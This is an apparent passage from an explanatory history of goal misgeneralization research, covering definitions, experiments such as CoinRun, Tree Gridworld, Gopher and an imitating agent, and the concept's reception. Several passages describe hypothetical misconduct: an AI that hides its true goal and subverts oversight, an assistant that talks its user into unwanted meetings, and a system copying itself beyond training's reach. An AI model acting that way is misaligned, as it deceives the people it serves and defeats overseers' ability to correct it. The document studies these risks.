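Langosco and colleagues also list two conditions that they consider necessary for goal misgeneralization. First, training must be varied enough for the agent to learn skills that still work in a new environment, since otherwise it only memorizes sequences of actions. Second, some proxy must be correlated with the reward during training but not afterward. A policy that does well in training must be pursuing something correlated with the reward, so without such a proxy there is no wrong goal for it to learn.

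Both conditions are easy to meet, because almost any realistic task requires varied training and complex environments are full of proxies. Whether an agent learns a proxy then depends mostly on its inductive bias. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to favor proxies that are easier to learn than the real objective, either because they involve simpler features or because they are denser, meaning the agent gets feedback on them more often. Keys were denser than chests. Langosco's group also cites a 2010 paper by Satinder Singh and others, which found that agents with limited experience or computing power often earn more of the true reward when they train on a proxy. A designer might therefore have a good reason to encourage proxies, and an agent that has learned one may look successful as long as conditions stay the same.

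### Two ways to book a flight

DeepMind's definition covers every kind of machine learning. It describes a model as a function $f_\theta$ from inputs to outputs, with parameters θ. Training adjusts the parameters to score well on the training data, and the score may come from a game, labeled examples or human ratings. Problems can arise when two settings of the parameters both score well in training but behave differently on new inputs. Which setting training produces depends on inductive bias and on chance, including the network's random initial parameters.

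Shah and colleagues illustrate this with a program that books flights. It weighs up three features of each flight, and two possible settings of its weights are

$$\theta_1 = [-1, -5, -3] \qquad \theta_2 = [1, -5, 2]$$

Both θ₁ and θ₂ satisfy all four constraints that the training data impose on the weights. Both penalize one feature heavily, with a weight of −5. They differ on the other two features, the flight's cost and whether it is at night. θ₁ penalizes both, as most travelers would, while θ₂ rewards both.

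A simplified version of the arithmetic shows how such different preferences can fit the same data. Suppose each feature is either 0 or 1, and the program has to choose between two flights, only one of which has the heavily penalized feature. With θ₁, the flight without that feature wins by at least

$$5 - 1 - 3 = 1$$

point, even if it is the expensive one and flies at night. With θ₂, it wins by at least

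$$5 - 1 - 2 = 2$$

points, even if it is the cheap one and flies by day. The two settings make the same choice every time, so no number of training examples of this kind could distinguish them.

Now suppose the two flights are equal on the heavily penalized feature, and one is an expensive night flight while the other is a cheap day flight. Compared with the day flight, the night flight scores

$$\theta_1: \; -1 - 3 = -4 \qquad\qquad \theta_2: \; 1 + 2 = 3$$

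The program with θ₁ books the cheap day flight, and the program with θ₂ books the expensive night flight. Neither program has malfunctioned, and neither uses a complex search process. A single training example of this kind would have ruled out θ₂, just as moving a few coins in training was enough to change what the CoinRun agents pursued.

If each constraint requires one flight to outscore another, then any weighted average of the two settings also satisfies all four constraints, so the training data are compatible with a whole range of travelers. For example, the halfway point, [0, −5, −0.5], describes a traveler who is indifferent to one of the disputed features and only mildly averse to the other.

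Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every weight in θ₁ changes the numbers but produces the same bookings. Langosco and colleagues distinguish two types of ambiguity, following Amin and Singh's work on inferring rewards from behavior. Rescaling a reward is an example of representational unidentifiability, which no observation can resolve and which doesn't affect what an agent should do. In experimental unidentifiability, two rewards agree in every situation observed so far but would lead to different behavior in others. Goal misgeneralization can arise only from the second type.

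### What counts as capable

So far this describes any failure to generalize, including one in which the model produces nonsense. To isolate goal misgeneralization, Shah and colleagues use tasks to define what it means for a model to have a capability and what it means for it to have a goal.

A model is *capable* of a task in some setting if people can quickly tune it to do the task well there, compared with the time needed to learn the task from scratch. Tuning might mean a little extra training or, for a language model, a better prompt. A model's behavior is *consistent with a goal* if the model already does the corresponding task well without tuning, so a goal in this sense is a kind of capability. Behavior can be consistent with several goals at once. The goals consistent with the model's behavior in training are its train goals, and those consistent with its behavior in the new setting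 are its test goals.

Goal misgeneralization then requires three things in the new setting:

- The model is capable of the intended goal.
- Its behavior is not consistent with the intended goal.
- Its behavior is consistent with some other goal.

In CoinRun, the agent's train goals include reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level. When the coin moves, only reaching the end remains as a test goal. DeepMind's definition also requires capability, which the original experiments did not quite test. Agents trained with 2 percent of the coins moved learned to pursue coins, but they had trained that way from the start. To apply the definition strictly, an experimenter would briefly train the finished agent on levels with moved coins, then check how much longer an untrained network needs to do equally well. The finished agent can already jump chasms and avoid enemies, so it would presumably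 need much less training.

A reader of Mikulik's note had also proposed measuring capability against a system trained from scratch, but that method required first inferring the agent's goal from its behavior. DeepMind's test does not need this step because it concerns the *intended* goal, which the designers already know. The test does not define "quickly", however, and Shah and colleagues describe their account of capability as provisional.

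The definition also does not require a sharp line between training and deployment. *More examples of goal misgeneralization* (2022), a companion post by the DeepMind group, considers systems that never stop learning. Whenever such a system acts, one can treat everything it has experienced so far as training and the current situation as the test. Further learning might correct a wrong goal, but not if the system does something irreversible first. The post's example is a system that copies itself to a server that the training process cannot reach.

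### Where the definitions disagree

The most obvious difference is in scope. Langosco and colleagues deliberately limited their definition to reinforcement learning because they thought capabilities and goals were easiest to tell apart there. An agent's capabilities correspond roughly to its understanding of how the environment works, and its goal corresponds to the reward. An image classifier has no such division. If it labels a photograph of an empty meadow "cow", its goal might be to detect grass, or it might just be bad at recognizing cows. Under DeepMind's definition, the classifier was capable of the intended task if a few photographs of cows on beaches are enough to correct it. Its behavior was also consistent with detecting grass, so by this definition some familiar cases of shortcut learning are also cases of goal misgeneralization.

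DeepMind's definition requires that the model be capable of the intended goal, so the two definitions can classify the same behavior differently even within reinforcement learning. In the second maze, an agent that had trained on a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line. If the designers wanted lines, this is goal misgeneralization under the agents-and-devices definition, because the agent went purposefully to the gem and earned no reward. But Ramanauskas and Şimşek later found that some agents of this kind probably could not detect red lines. Under DeepMind's definition, the classification depends on how fast such an agent could learn to reach them. If it had to learn to detect red almost from scratch, its choice of the gem would be a failure of capability instead.

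Shah and colleagues count the extra requirement as an advantage because it more precisely identifies the situations that concern them. They are right about diagnosis. If an agent can reach the red line but doesn't, its designer should work on its goal rather than its perception. The requirement seems less helpful for judging danger. A system that is very good at acquiring money, and does that instead of the medical research it was meant to do, could cause just as much harm even if it were incapable of the research.

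DeepMind's definition also admits empty goals more easily. Any behavior is consistent with the task "do whatever this model does", which closely resembles the second of Armstrong and Mindermann's absurd explanations. If that counted as a goal, a model that produced gibberish in a new setting would be pursuing one. The agents-and-devices definition guards against this by requiring the goal to explain the behavior better than a fixed rule does. Shah and colleagues instead rely on people to recognize which tasks are worth mentioning.

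In practice this seems to work reasonably well. In the comments on *More examples of goal misgeneralization*, a member of the group describes an experiment they rejected. They had guessed that a language model that summarizes news articles might learn that stating real-world facts is important, and would therefore invent facts when summarizing essays that contained none. It sometimes did, but their overall impression was that "it does weird stuff", with no sign that it was competently pursuing a goal. This was a judgment call, and another group might have decided differently.

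Barnett's red-seeking lunar lander follows three rules, which land it in a red crater when the landing pad is blue. This is clearly goal misgeneralization under DeepMind's definition, provided that a little retraining would teach the lander to respond to blue. Under the agents-and-devices definition, the answer depends on what devices can observe. If they can observe the direction of red ground, a table with three entries explains the flight perfectly, so the lander may well count as a device, and this would not be a case of goal misgeneralization. If they can observe only the ground directly ahead, "it goes to red ground" is probably the better explanation, which would make the lander an agent.

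Barnett devised the lander as an example of competent failure without internal search, so it is awkward for a definition to exclude it because its rules are too simple. Still, the agents-and-devices definition has some merit here, because a device is a system that an observer understands better through its rules than through a goal, and the lander's three rules are very easy to understand.

### Goals without search

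Both definitions can be applied without looking inside a network. The agents-and-devices definition uses only the record of what a system did. Both of its sums concern probabilities of trajectories, so a network that plans ahead and one with well-tuned reflexes get the same result if they follow the same trajectories. DeepMind's definition uses only performance on tasks, with and without tuning. Shah and colleagues state that a model need not represent its goal internally or desire to achieve it. A mesa-optimizer with the wrong objective and a collection of habits can both be cases of goal misgeneralization under either definition.

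Langosco and colleagues distinguished goal misgeneralization from mesa-optimization. They conceded that, under a sufficiently broad definition of a mesa-optimizer, goal misgeneralization might be the same as having a misaligned one, but they preferred a term that did not depend on any notion of optimization and that emphasized the link to generalization. That preference is slightly at odds with their own footnote, which explains "goal" as optimizing behavior. The two are compatible if a system can behave as if it were optimizing without doing so internally, which is the point of the intentional stance.

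Separating goal misgeneralization from mesa-optimization left some of the concerns from 2019 outside the new concept. A mesa-optimizer might have the correct objective but pursue it by unacceptable means. Langosco and colleagues mention a system built to make accurate predictions, which could do so by making self-fulfilling prophecies. Its goal is the intended one, so it has not misgeneralized. They also note that mesa-optimization might lead to deception or power-seeking during training, without any distribution shift, whereas they define goal misgeneralization as a failure under distribution shift.

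Deception is the more serious omission. The system that Hubinger and colleagues feared most would behave well in every test until it judged that the threat of modification had passed. Both definitions identify a wrong goal by how a system behaves in a new setting, so they could classify this system correctly only after it had acted on the wrong goal. Until then, its behavior would be consistent with the intended goal, and only examining its internal workings could reveal the wrong one.

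### Telling it apart from specification gaming

Langosco and colleagues and Shah and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralization from reward misspecification in slightly different ways. Langosco and colleagues use the reward the model earns. In reward misspecification, a model behaves in an unintended way and still earns a high reward, as the burning boat did when it outscored human players, while in goal misgeneralization it earns a low reward because it is pursuing something else. Shah and colleagues use whether the reward was specified correctly.

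In CoinRun the two tests agree. The reward is a few lines of code that anyone can run on a new level, and it returns zero when the agent runs past the coin. Langosco and colleagues point out that a bad reward can produce a failure that looks much the same. Suppose the designers had rewarded the agent for reaching the end of the level, assuming the coin would always be there. The agent would behave the same way, doing well in training and running past the coin when the coin was moved, but it would collect its full reward, and the remedy would be to rewrite the reward.

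The distinction is much harder to apply when the reward comes from people. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a language model that follows instructions, to be helpful, truthful and harmless by having human labelers compare its answers. It would still give detailed advice on how to rob a grocery store. This was competent behavior, but it is unclear whether it would have earned a low reward. As *More examples of goal misgeneralization* explains, OpenAI had told the labelers to put helpfulness ahead of the other two criteria during training, so they might have rated the advice highly. In that case the model was doing what its training rewarded, and the fault lay in the instructions to the labelers.

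The DeepMind group asked the people who had built InstructGPT how labelers would have rated such answers. They guessed that the ratings would have varied a lot, with some high and others low. The group therefore proposed a counterfactual test, which asks how the labelers would have reacted if the model had politely declined to answer. The advice on robbery is goal misgeneralization if they would have preferred the refusal, and specification gaming if they would have preferred the advice.

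The test is sensible, but it depends on a fact that may not exist. A game's reward function has a definite value even in situations that never came up in training, whereas a group of labelers has no settled opinion about an answer none of them saw. If they would have split evenly, there is no clear answer to how the group would have rated it. The researchers expected the problem to grow as systems become more complicated, because it will be harder to analyze the ratings a system received and to work out what the ratings would have been for something it did not do.

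## October 2022: DeepMind's collection of examples

The 2021 demonstrations all came from agents playing Procgen games, so they might have reflected something about those games rather than about learning in general. DeepMind's paper repeated the CoinRun experiment and added examples from two gridworlds, a three-dimensional game and two language models.

The group had three requirements for an example. The model has to behave well in training and badly in the new situation. It has to visibly keep abilities it had in training. And an observer has to be able to attribute a goal to it, meaning that it does some non-trivial task about as well as possible. The last requirement excludes the many models that keep some of their skills in a new situation but do nothing that a short description would predict.

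These requirements are looser than the same paper's formal definition, which depends on whether a little tuning would make the model good at the intended task. They are also much easier to apply, since someone watching a video of the agent can check most of them.

### Shields after the monsters are gone

In Monster Gridworld, an agent collects apples while monsters chase it. Shah and colleagues gave the agent 1 point for each apple and took away 1 point when a monster caught it. The grid also contains shields. If a monster catches an agent that has a shield, the agent loses no points, and the monster and the shield both disappear.

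A shield earns no points itself, so it is worthless without monsters, just as a key is worthless without a chest. The number of monsters falls during the episode, and once none are left, the agent should collect only apples. The agent sees the whole grid, so it has the information it needs to tell when the monsters are gone.

The group trained one agent on 25-step episodes and tested it on 200-step episodes. The agent collected shields early on, when it needed them, but after the last monster was gone it kept collecting many extra shields and did not switch completely to apples. Another agent, trained on 100-step episodes, also began with shields but then collected apples almost exclusively.

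This is probably because monsters are nearly always around during the first 25 steps, so "collect shields while there are monsters" and "collect shields" earn about the same reward in training. A 100-step episode includes a period without monsters, when collecting shields wastes time, so the two goals earn different rewards.

The rules and objects are the same in training and testing, and the first 25 steps of a test episode look just like a training episode. The agent creates the unfamiliar situation itself by using up its shields on the monsters. Comparing the two environments beforehand would not have revealed a problem unless the designers had considered how the agent would change the environment.

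This failure is milder than the one in CoinRun, because the agent still collects apples. It could also come from wrong expectations rather than a wrong goal. An agent that cared only about its score would hoard shields too if it expected more monsters to appear, and an agent that has hardly ever seen a grid without monsters has had little chance to learn that no more will come. Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that behavior alone cannot rule out this explanation. Under either explanation, the description "it collects apples and shields" predicts what the agent does.

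### Cutting down the last tree

Tree Gridworld has no separate test phase. The agent earns reward by chopping trees, which removes them, and new trees grow faster when more trees are standing. The group never reset the environment, so the agent kept learning throughout one endless episode.

A made-up growth rule shows why this is a trap. Suppose the grid has room for ten trees, and the chance that a new one appears at each step, with n trees standing, is

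$$p(n) = \max(0.0001,\; 0.03\,n)$$

An agent that keeps nine trees standing can chop a new one whenever it appears, which gives it about

$$0.03 \times 9 \times 1000 = 270$$

trees in 1,000 steps. An agent that chops everything in sight gets its first ten trees quickly and then waits 10,000 steps, on average, for the next. If it chops that one immediately, it has to wait just as long again.

At first, DeepMind's agent was bad at chopping trees, so the forest stayed full. An agent with the goal of chopping sustainably and one with the goal of chopping as fast as possible would both have tried to chop more at that stage. The two goals lead to different behavior only once the agent can chop trees faster than they grow back. When DeepMind's agent reached that point, it kept chopping until the whole forest was gone. Its reward then stayed close to zero for a long time, until the trees had slowly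 grown back and it learned to leave some standing.

The group built this example to answer the common suggestion that a system would correct a wrong goal if it never stopped learning. The agent did correct its goal, and one reader of the group's forum post argued that the example therefore showed a success. The reader wrote that a simple learner has to make a mistake once to learn from it, and that a more sophisticated one might have foreseen the shortage.

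The agent did recover in this forest, but only because a few trees eventually grew back on their own. The DeepMind group pointed out that a slight change to the rules, so that no trees grow back once all are gone, would make recovery impossible. The ability to plan ahead would help only an agent whose goal already included future trees.

A harder objection to answer is that the agent's mistake may have been ignorance. Until the collapse, it had never seen a sparse forest, so it could not have known that growth slows down when trees are scarce. Under DeepMind's formal definition, the answer depends on how quickly the agent can learn to chop sustainably. Its long recovery suggests that it learns this slowly, but it must have spent much of that time with no trees to practice on. A better test would be to copy the agent just before the collapse and train the copy in forests that start with only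 a few trees.

### "What's 6?"

Gopher is a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters. In this example, the training that counts under the definition of goal misgeneralization is few-shot learning, in which the model reads a few worked examples in its prompt and continues in the same way while its parameters stay fixed.

Shah and colleagues gave Gopher ten examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. Every expression contained two unknown variables, so the model had to ask the user for both values before working out the answer. The group then gave it new expressions with no unknowns, one unknown or three.

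Gopher correctly handled problems with one or three unknowns. When there were none, it still always asked the user at least one question, such as "What's 6?", before it answered.

Gopher's correct results show that it was not following the rule "ask exactly two questions", although the ten examples were consistent with it. A model following that rule would have asked too many questions when there was one unknown and too few when there were three. Gopher asked as many questions as there were unknowns, except when there were none.

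The idea behind the experiment was that an AI system might come to value gathering information for its own sake if it always needed information to do its task. Gopher's behavior gives this only limited support. A model that valued information in itself might be expected to ask extra questions about the longer expressions too. A simpler explanation is that Gopher continued the pattern in its ten examples, all of which had a question after the expression. Either way, Gopher could still do arithmetic and hold a conversation while doing something the user did not want.

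Gopher's failure is the least harmful in the collection, and probably the easiest to prevent. One worked example with no unknowns would have shown that Gopher could sometimes answer immediately.

### Following the wrong leader

The group's most striking example came from another DeepMind team's agent, published in March 2022, that learns by watching others. Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, placed the agent in a simulated landscape with bumpy ground, obstacles and several colored spheres. The agent has to visit the spheres repeatedly in a particular order. The order changes each episode, and the agent has to work it out.

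A sphere visited in the correct order gives 1 point, and so does the first sphere of the episode. A wrong sphere costs 1 point, after which the agent can start again from there. Returning to the sphere it has just left gives nothing. The agent can go around the cycle in either direction, so with n spheres the chance of guessing a correct order is

$$\frac{2}{(n-1)!}$$

With five spheres, the chance of guessing the right order is 1 in 12, and wrong guesses lose reward. In training, a scripted expert that knew the order walked from sphere to sphere and at some point disappeared. The best strategy was to follow the expert, remember its route and continue alone.

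The agent became very good at this. In 1,000 trials, every cycle it completed went in the direction the expert had shown. It could even follow an expert whose movements were 50 percent random noise, although it had never encountered a noisy expert in training.

Bhoopchand and colleagues also tested what happened when the expert was wrong. If the expert switched to an incorrect order halfway through, the agent kept following it. If the expert demonstrated an incorrect order and then disappeared, the agent repeated the incorrect route alone. The team listed this as a limitation of their work and called it "unsurprising", because the agent had encountered only near-perfect experts. They named the problem "objective misgeneralisation" and cited Shah's paper, then forthcoming, under the title *Objective misgeneralization: A consequential robustness failure*.

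In a harsher test, Shah's group replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visits the spheres in the worst possible order. The agent followed it and did far worse than a random policy.

The scoring rules show how following can be worse than guessing. Suppose there are five spheres and an agent always picks the next one at random from the other four. Just after a mistake, two of the four are correct, because either direction is allowed. One is wrong, and the last is the sphere it came from. The average score for the next visit is

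$$\frac{2 - 1 + 0}{4} = +\frac{1}{4}$$

Just after a correct step the agent is committed to a direction, so only one sphere is correct and two are wrong:

$$\frac{1 - 2 + 0}{4} = -\frac{1}{4}$$

A random agent's gains and losses therefore roughly cancel out. An anti-expert can visit the same five spheres in a star-shaped order that never includes a correct step. An agent that follows the anti-expert through ten spheres gains 1 point for the first and loses 1 for each of the other nine, for a total of −8.

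The agent has a memory and receives its own reward as an input at every step, so it could in principle learn within a few spheres that its partner was misleading it. In training, though, following the expert had always earned reward. The agent had never needed to respond to a penalty by no longer trusting its partner, so it had no reason to learn to do so.

Inside the agent's network, Bhoopchand and colleagues found a neuron that became active whenever the agent was in a sphere, regardless of the reward it received there, and neurons that registered whether the expert was present. This is some evidence that the agent tracked spheres and partners more than reward, but other neurons may well have registered the reward.

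Shah and colleagues describe the agent's goal as following the red agent, its partner in their videos. That cannot be quite right, because the agent continues the route after its partner has gone. "Repeat what the partner showed" is better but still ambiguous, because the agent might have memorized a path across the landscape or the order of the spheres' colors. Bhoopchand and colleagues acknowledged that they had not distinguished these possibilities, and suggested moving the spheres when the expert disappears.

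Even so, this is stronger evidence than the gridworlds. The team that trained the agent was trying to build a capable imitator, not to produce a wrong goal. The behavior was also reliable enough that Shah and colleagues could use randomly chosen episodes for its main videos on the paper's website. The main videos for Monster Gridworld are hand-picked, with random ones available separately.

### A quiz question about burglary

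The other example that the group found rather than built was InstructGPT, which gave detailed answers to requests for help with crimes. It is only a possible case of goal misgeneralization, because OpenAI had told its labelers to put helpfulness first, and nobody knows whether the labelers would have preferred a refusal.

DeepMind has since used the case for teaching. Shah and Krakovna, in *AGI safety course workbook*, include a quiz by Krakovna in which students classify failures by asking two questions:

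| | Was the training data incorrect? | Does the system act competently toward a goal? |
|---|---|---|
| **Specification gaming** | Yes | Yes |
| **Goal misgeneralization** | No | Yes |
| **Capability misgeneralization** | No | No |

Some of the cases are easy to classify. A robot is supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and its reward depends on the height of the red block's bottom face. It flips the red block over, which raises that face without stacking anything. This is specification gaming, because the robot was competent but the reward was wrong. When a user asks the language model GPT-3 to repeat a certain odd string of characters, it returns something else, and it is hard to see any goal in that behavior.

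In the InstructGPT case, a user asks how to break into a neighbor's house, and the model provides instructions. InstructGPT clearly acts competently, but students can't answer the first question without knowing how the labelers would have rated a burglary plan. The best answer here is therefore "It depends", which students can give when they lack information.

The distinction between specification gaming and goal misgeneralization matters in practice, even when nobody can tell which one caused a failure. A developer who suspects specification gaming would rewrite the instructions to labelers, while one who suspects goal misgeneralization would add harmful requests to the training data. For InstructGPT, doing both would have made sense.

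### How much coaxing the examples needed

After the paper came out, a reader asked how hard the examples had been to find and whether the results had taken much tweaking. Shah answered from memory and warned that some details were probably wrong. He said that the imitating agent and InstructGPT examples had needed no tweaking and that the Gopher experiment had worked immediately.

Monster Gridworld took much more effort. The group wanted from the start to show an agent that needs shields in short episodes and keeps collecting them in long ones. But early agents learned to run around the monsters and ignored the shields, so the group made the monsters faster than the agent. Other agents never learned to plan a route and seemed to wander. Shah thought the apples and shields might have been so close together that planning helped little, in which case the group probably removed some apples or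 enlarged the grid.

Tree Gridworld started as a version of Monster Gridworld without episodes. The researchers could not find a learning algorithm that worked in it, and the agent typically failed even to collect shields. After quite a while, they realized that they could show a similar problem without shields. The simpler environment needed only a little adjustment.

Most of these changes were meant to make the agent competent, which suggests that the group did not simply keep adjusting its environments until the agents learned a wrong goal. In these small environments, competence seems to have been harder to produce than a wrong goal. The faster monsters are a partial exception, because they made shields essential and so strengthened the habit that the experiment was meant to reveal.

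The group also tried many other ideas that never worked well enough to publish, including the news summarizer that invented facts. Shah did not say how many, so the collection shows that goal misgeneralization can happen in several kinds of learning system, but not how often. Another reader concluded that models can misgeneralize in odd circumstances while staying surprisingly competent, but usually don't. Shah agreed about the systems of the time but not about future ones, which he expected to be more general and more competent. He added that language models in odd circumstances still look competent in some respects, but behaved so strangely that the group had trouble attributing any simple goal to them.

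### Rulers and snow

Researchers had known of related failures in image classification for years. One classifier learned to treat a ruler in a photograph as a sign that a skin tumor was malignant, because doctors tend to measure the growths that worry them. Another distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Researchers had trained it on photographs of wolves in snow to see whether people would notice what it had learned.

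DeepMind's paper treats such cases as goal misgeneralization. The tumor classifier does well in training and badly on more varied photographs, but it is still very good at finding rulers. So it meets the three requirements, if finding rulers counts as a goal.

Calling the classifier's use of rulers a goal adds little. The classifier only gives a label and has no obstacles to overcome, so "it is trying to find rulers" predicts exactly the same labels as "it uses rulers as a cue". The word "goal" is useful for the CoinRun agent because the agent reaches the same end by different means. Every level requires different jumps, and someone who knows that the agent is heading for the right-hand wall can predict that it will find a way past an obstacle it has never seen.

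The claim that the classifier stays competent also has a problem. Hadshar (2023) points out in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* that a system that has learned to detect rulers will fail to detect cancer on more varied data, which is also a failure of capability. Hadshar argues that a very wrong goal often ruins performance in this way, and that people are then unlikely to deploy the system. This is only partly reassuring, because many tests use data much like the training set, and a hospital that tests the classifier on such photographs will find that it performs well.

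Victoria Krakovna, a co-author of the DeepMind paper, was careful about applying the word "goal" even to the agents. In a 2023 interview that Hadshar quotes, she called the examples so far "behavioral" goal misgeneralization, in which several behaviors coincide in training but differ later. She said the group could present such a system as having learned the wrong goal, "but we can't actually say that it has learned a goal". It might just be following the wrong heuristic. She used the term partly as shorthand and thought a proper diagnosis would require better interpretability tools.

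### From wrong goals to deception

The paper also describes hypothetical systems that are more capable. In one scenario, a digital assistant that learns to arrange its user's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic picks up the goal of arranging meetings in person. When the pandemic comes, the user would rather have a video call. The assistant knows this but talks the user into going out.

As in the existing examples, training never distinguished the intended goal from the one the assistant learned, because the user had always wanted to meet in person. But the assistant also understands that the user disagrees and uses its skill with language to get its way. None of the five existing systems did anything like that. The imitating agent, for example, kept incurring penalties and made no attempt to hide it.

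Shah and colleagues compare two possible forms of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with a broad, human-like range of abilities. The first does what its designers intend. The second has a different goal and is smart enough to know that its designers would penalize it for revealing that goal. Both behave the same way during training and earn the same reward, so a correct reward cannot favor the first over the second. If training happens to produce the second, it will try to subvert human oversight to pursue its own goal.

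The argument from the examples to this conclusion depends on two claims. The first, that a correct reward can leave the goal undetermined, is well supported, since the CoinRun and imitation agents show this happening. The second is that a system with such a goal might understand its training and hide its intentions. The group bases this second claim on an assumption about how capable future systems will be, and the agent that hoards shields provides no evidence for or against it.

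The second part also reintroduces internal search, which the definition had left out. An agent can go to the end of a level by habit, but to subvert oversight it would have to predict what its overseers will do and choose its actions accordingly.

Jacob Hilton, who had done interpretability work on an earlier CoinRun agent, made a similar point in another interview that Hadshar quotes. In a familiar story, an AI system trained to fetch coffee concludes that it must take over the world to do so. Hilton described this as misgeneralization at a very high level of abstraction. He said nobody had observed a failure at that level because no system at the time could reason that abstractly. He was fairly persuaded that misgeneralization would continue as systems gained that ability, but much less confident that it would look like the typical stories about AI systems seeking power.

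Shah and colleagues say training could produce either kind of system, but they do not estimate how likely the deceptive kind is. They ask other researchers to investigate how often goal misgeneralization occurs in practice.

### A short public list

The group also opened a public spreadsheet of examples and invited other researchers to add to it. Krakovna had done the same for specification gaming, and that list grew from around 60 examples in 2020 to more than 70 by 2023.

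The new list did not soon become comparable to the older one. A year after DeepMind's announcement, Hadshar drew on both lists to build a database of evidence about AI risk, and described the examples of goal misgeneralization as "sparse, open to interpretation, and not in themselves harmful". All the examples Hadshar found were demonstrations rather than cases from systems in use. A forum post, *Strongest real-world examples supporting AI risk claims?*, makes the same complaint about the existing collections in general and asks readers for cases from deployed systems. InstructGPT, which OpenAI's customers were already using, would have been an exception, but nobody could say for certain that it belonged on the list.

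Hadshar offers several explanations. The phenomenon may not affect AI systems to a harmful degree, or it may become common only in systems that pursue goals more consistently than 2023 systems did. Researchers may also have lacked the interpretability tools to identify it reliably.

Part of the gap probably exists because each example takes so much work to confirm. Researchers can often spot specification gaming by watching the training, but to find a misgeneralized goal they have to change the agent's circumstances, then show that it has kept its skills and that some other goal explains its behavior. DeepMind's imitating agent is on the list because its developers tested it with a teacher that demonstrated the wrong behavior.

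## Why machine learning researchers took up the idea, and what they objected to

Hubinger and colleagues had defined the problem in terms of an internal search that nobody could detect, but the experimenters of 2021 and 2022 needed only a record of what an agent did. That change may have won over machine learning researchers, who already studied distribution shift and had no particular reason to believe in hidden optimizers. There is decent evidence that it did, but other explanations fit some of the same facts, and one of the most prominent papers to use the idea soon reintroduced internal planning.

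### Written for robustness researchers

Koch and Langosco's team clearly had machine learning researchers in mind. They credit "Risks from Learned Optimization" as their main inspiration, but they treat learned optimizers as a special case of their subject and leave them out of the abstract. The abstract's first sentence presents goal misgeneralization as a type of "out-of-distribution" robustness failure, using the field's usual term for conditions unlike those of training.

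Koch and colleagues also compared objective robustness failures with adversarial examples, a problem that robustness researchers had already accepted. In image recognition, an adversarial example is usually an image that someone has altered too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make a classifier mislabel it. Koch and colleagues argued that objective robustness failures deserve their own category for much the same reason, because they too have distinct causes and create distinct problems.

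This framing also let Koch and colleagues point to existing methods that might help an agent learn what earns its reward. Some robustness researchers train a model on data from several environments and favor features whose relation to the right answer stays the same in all of them. For example, grass predicts "cow" in alpine photographs but not in beach photographs, while the animal's shape predicts it in both. Such methods would not have helped in ordinary CoinRun, because the coin is at the right-hand end of every level and the agent never sees reaching the coin separated from reaching the end.

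David Krueger, the first author of one of the methods they cited, joined the team for the 2022 version. He had already co-written a 2018 paper on AI alignment, so he was not simply a convert from robustness research. That paper used the term "reward-result gap" for the difference between what a model was trained for and what it appears to pursue.

At least one skeptic responded as the team had hoped. In a forum discussion, this reader complained that many people working on inner alignment had never defined it mathematically or given clear toy examples, so everyone meant something different by the term. After looking at the 2021 results, the reader approved of separating objective robustness from capability robustness because it avoided having to settle what "inner alignment" means. This is direct evidence for the explanation, but it comes from one person who already read alignment forums.

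The paper by Langosco and colleagues went from an ICML workshop in 2021 to the main conference in 2022, where the first keyword in its listing is robustness in deep learning. Both versions had dropped internal search, so that choice can't explain the move to the main conference. Between the two versions, Krueger joined and the team added the formal definition of agents and devices and new experiments such as the permeable wall. The acceptance doesn't show which of these changes persuaded the reviewers, or whether they cared about search at all.

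### Planning returns

Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann published a later version of *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* in 2024 at ICLR, another major machine learning conference. They complained that most earlier arguments about misaligned AI relied on abstract concepts, and that those which did discuss deep learning barely engaged with its research literature. Research on goal misgeneralization gave them published experiments to cite. Their main example was the keys-and-chests game, and they called InstructGPT's advice on crimes a speculative example.

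Like Mikulik, they also argued that more competence can make the effects of a wrong goal worse. Their example was a system with two learned parts, one that predicts what each action will lead to and one that scores the predicted outcomes. If the scores are systematically wrong, better predictions help the system plan more competently toward the wrong goal.

A simple calculation shows when this matters. Suppose a plan succeeds with probability $q$ and a failed plan costs nothing. The system has the wrong goal with probability $m$. A successful plan produces a benefit $V$ if the goal is right and a harm $H$ if it is wrong. The expected result is

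$$q\,\big[(1-m)V - mH\big]$$

Better predictions raise $q$, which helps only if the expression in brackets is positive, or

$$m < \frac{V}{V+H}$$

If better planning would do 99 times as much harm with a wrong goal as it would do good with the right one, it makes the expected result worse when the chance of a wrong goal exceeds 1 percent.

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann wanted to reach conclusions about systems that seek power, and for that a description of behavior was not enough. They therefore introduced "internally-represented goals". In the ICLR version, a policy plans toward such goals if it meets three conditions:

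- It represents features of its environment that its behavior could influence.
- It represents predictions about which plans lead to which outcomes.
- It consistently uses both to choose actions that it expects to bring about some favored outcomes.

This is fairly close to a mesa-optimizer. In a note to their preprint, the three considered a stricter definition that would require an internal reward or value function, which they thought would be closer still to the 2019 concept. They decided against it because it was hard to specify what would qualify. That was one of the difficulties that had held up experiments in 2019, since an experiment has to classify particular networks and so needs a more precise definition than a position paper does.

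So a paper about internal goals and planning passed peer review at a leading conference. Machine learning researchers evidently did not reject every argument about what happens inside a system. They could use the old term "mesa-optimization" once they had a mechanism to show. The preprint also cites *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in transformers*, a 2023 study in which Johannes von Oswald and others reverse-engineered small networks and found a simple optimization procedure inside them, along with its objective.

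### How far the term spread

By 2025 goal misgeneralization had become a standard term in AI safety. DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) names specification gaming and goal misgeneralization as the two sources of misalignment. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* names nearly the same pair and describes the CoinRun experiment to explain the second. It also says that reward tampering, in which a system interferes with the process that delivers its reward, can be seen as a kind of goal misgeneralization. This use of the term is much broader than the CoinRun case. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites both 2022 papers and a 2025 paper on preventing goal misgeneralization.

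All three documents are about safety, so they are weak evidence of interest in the rest of machine learning. DeepMind's is also not independent, because DeepMind had published one of the two founding papers. In a 2023 workshop paper, *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, Dorn, Alex and Krueger observed that researchers had dissected many examples of badly specified goals but that few works had studied goal misgeneralization, which they called relatively new. Krueger had worked on the ICML paper, so this paper was not independent either.

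### Benchmarks, videos and DeepMind

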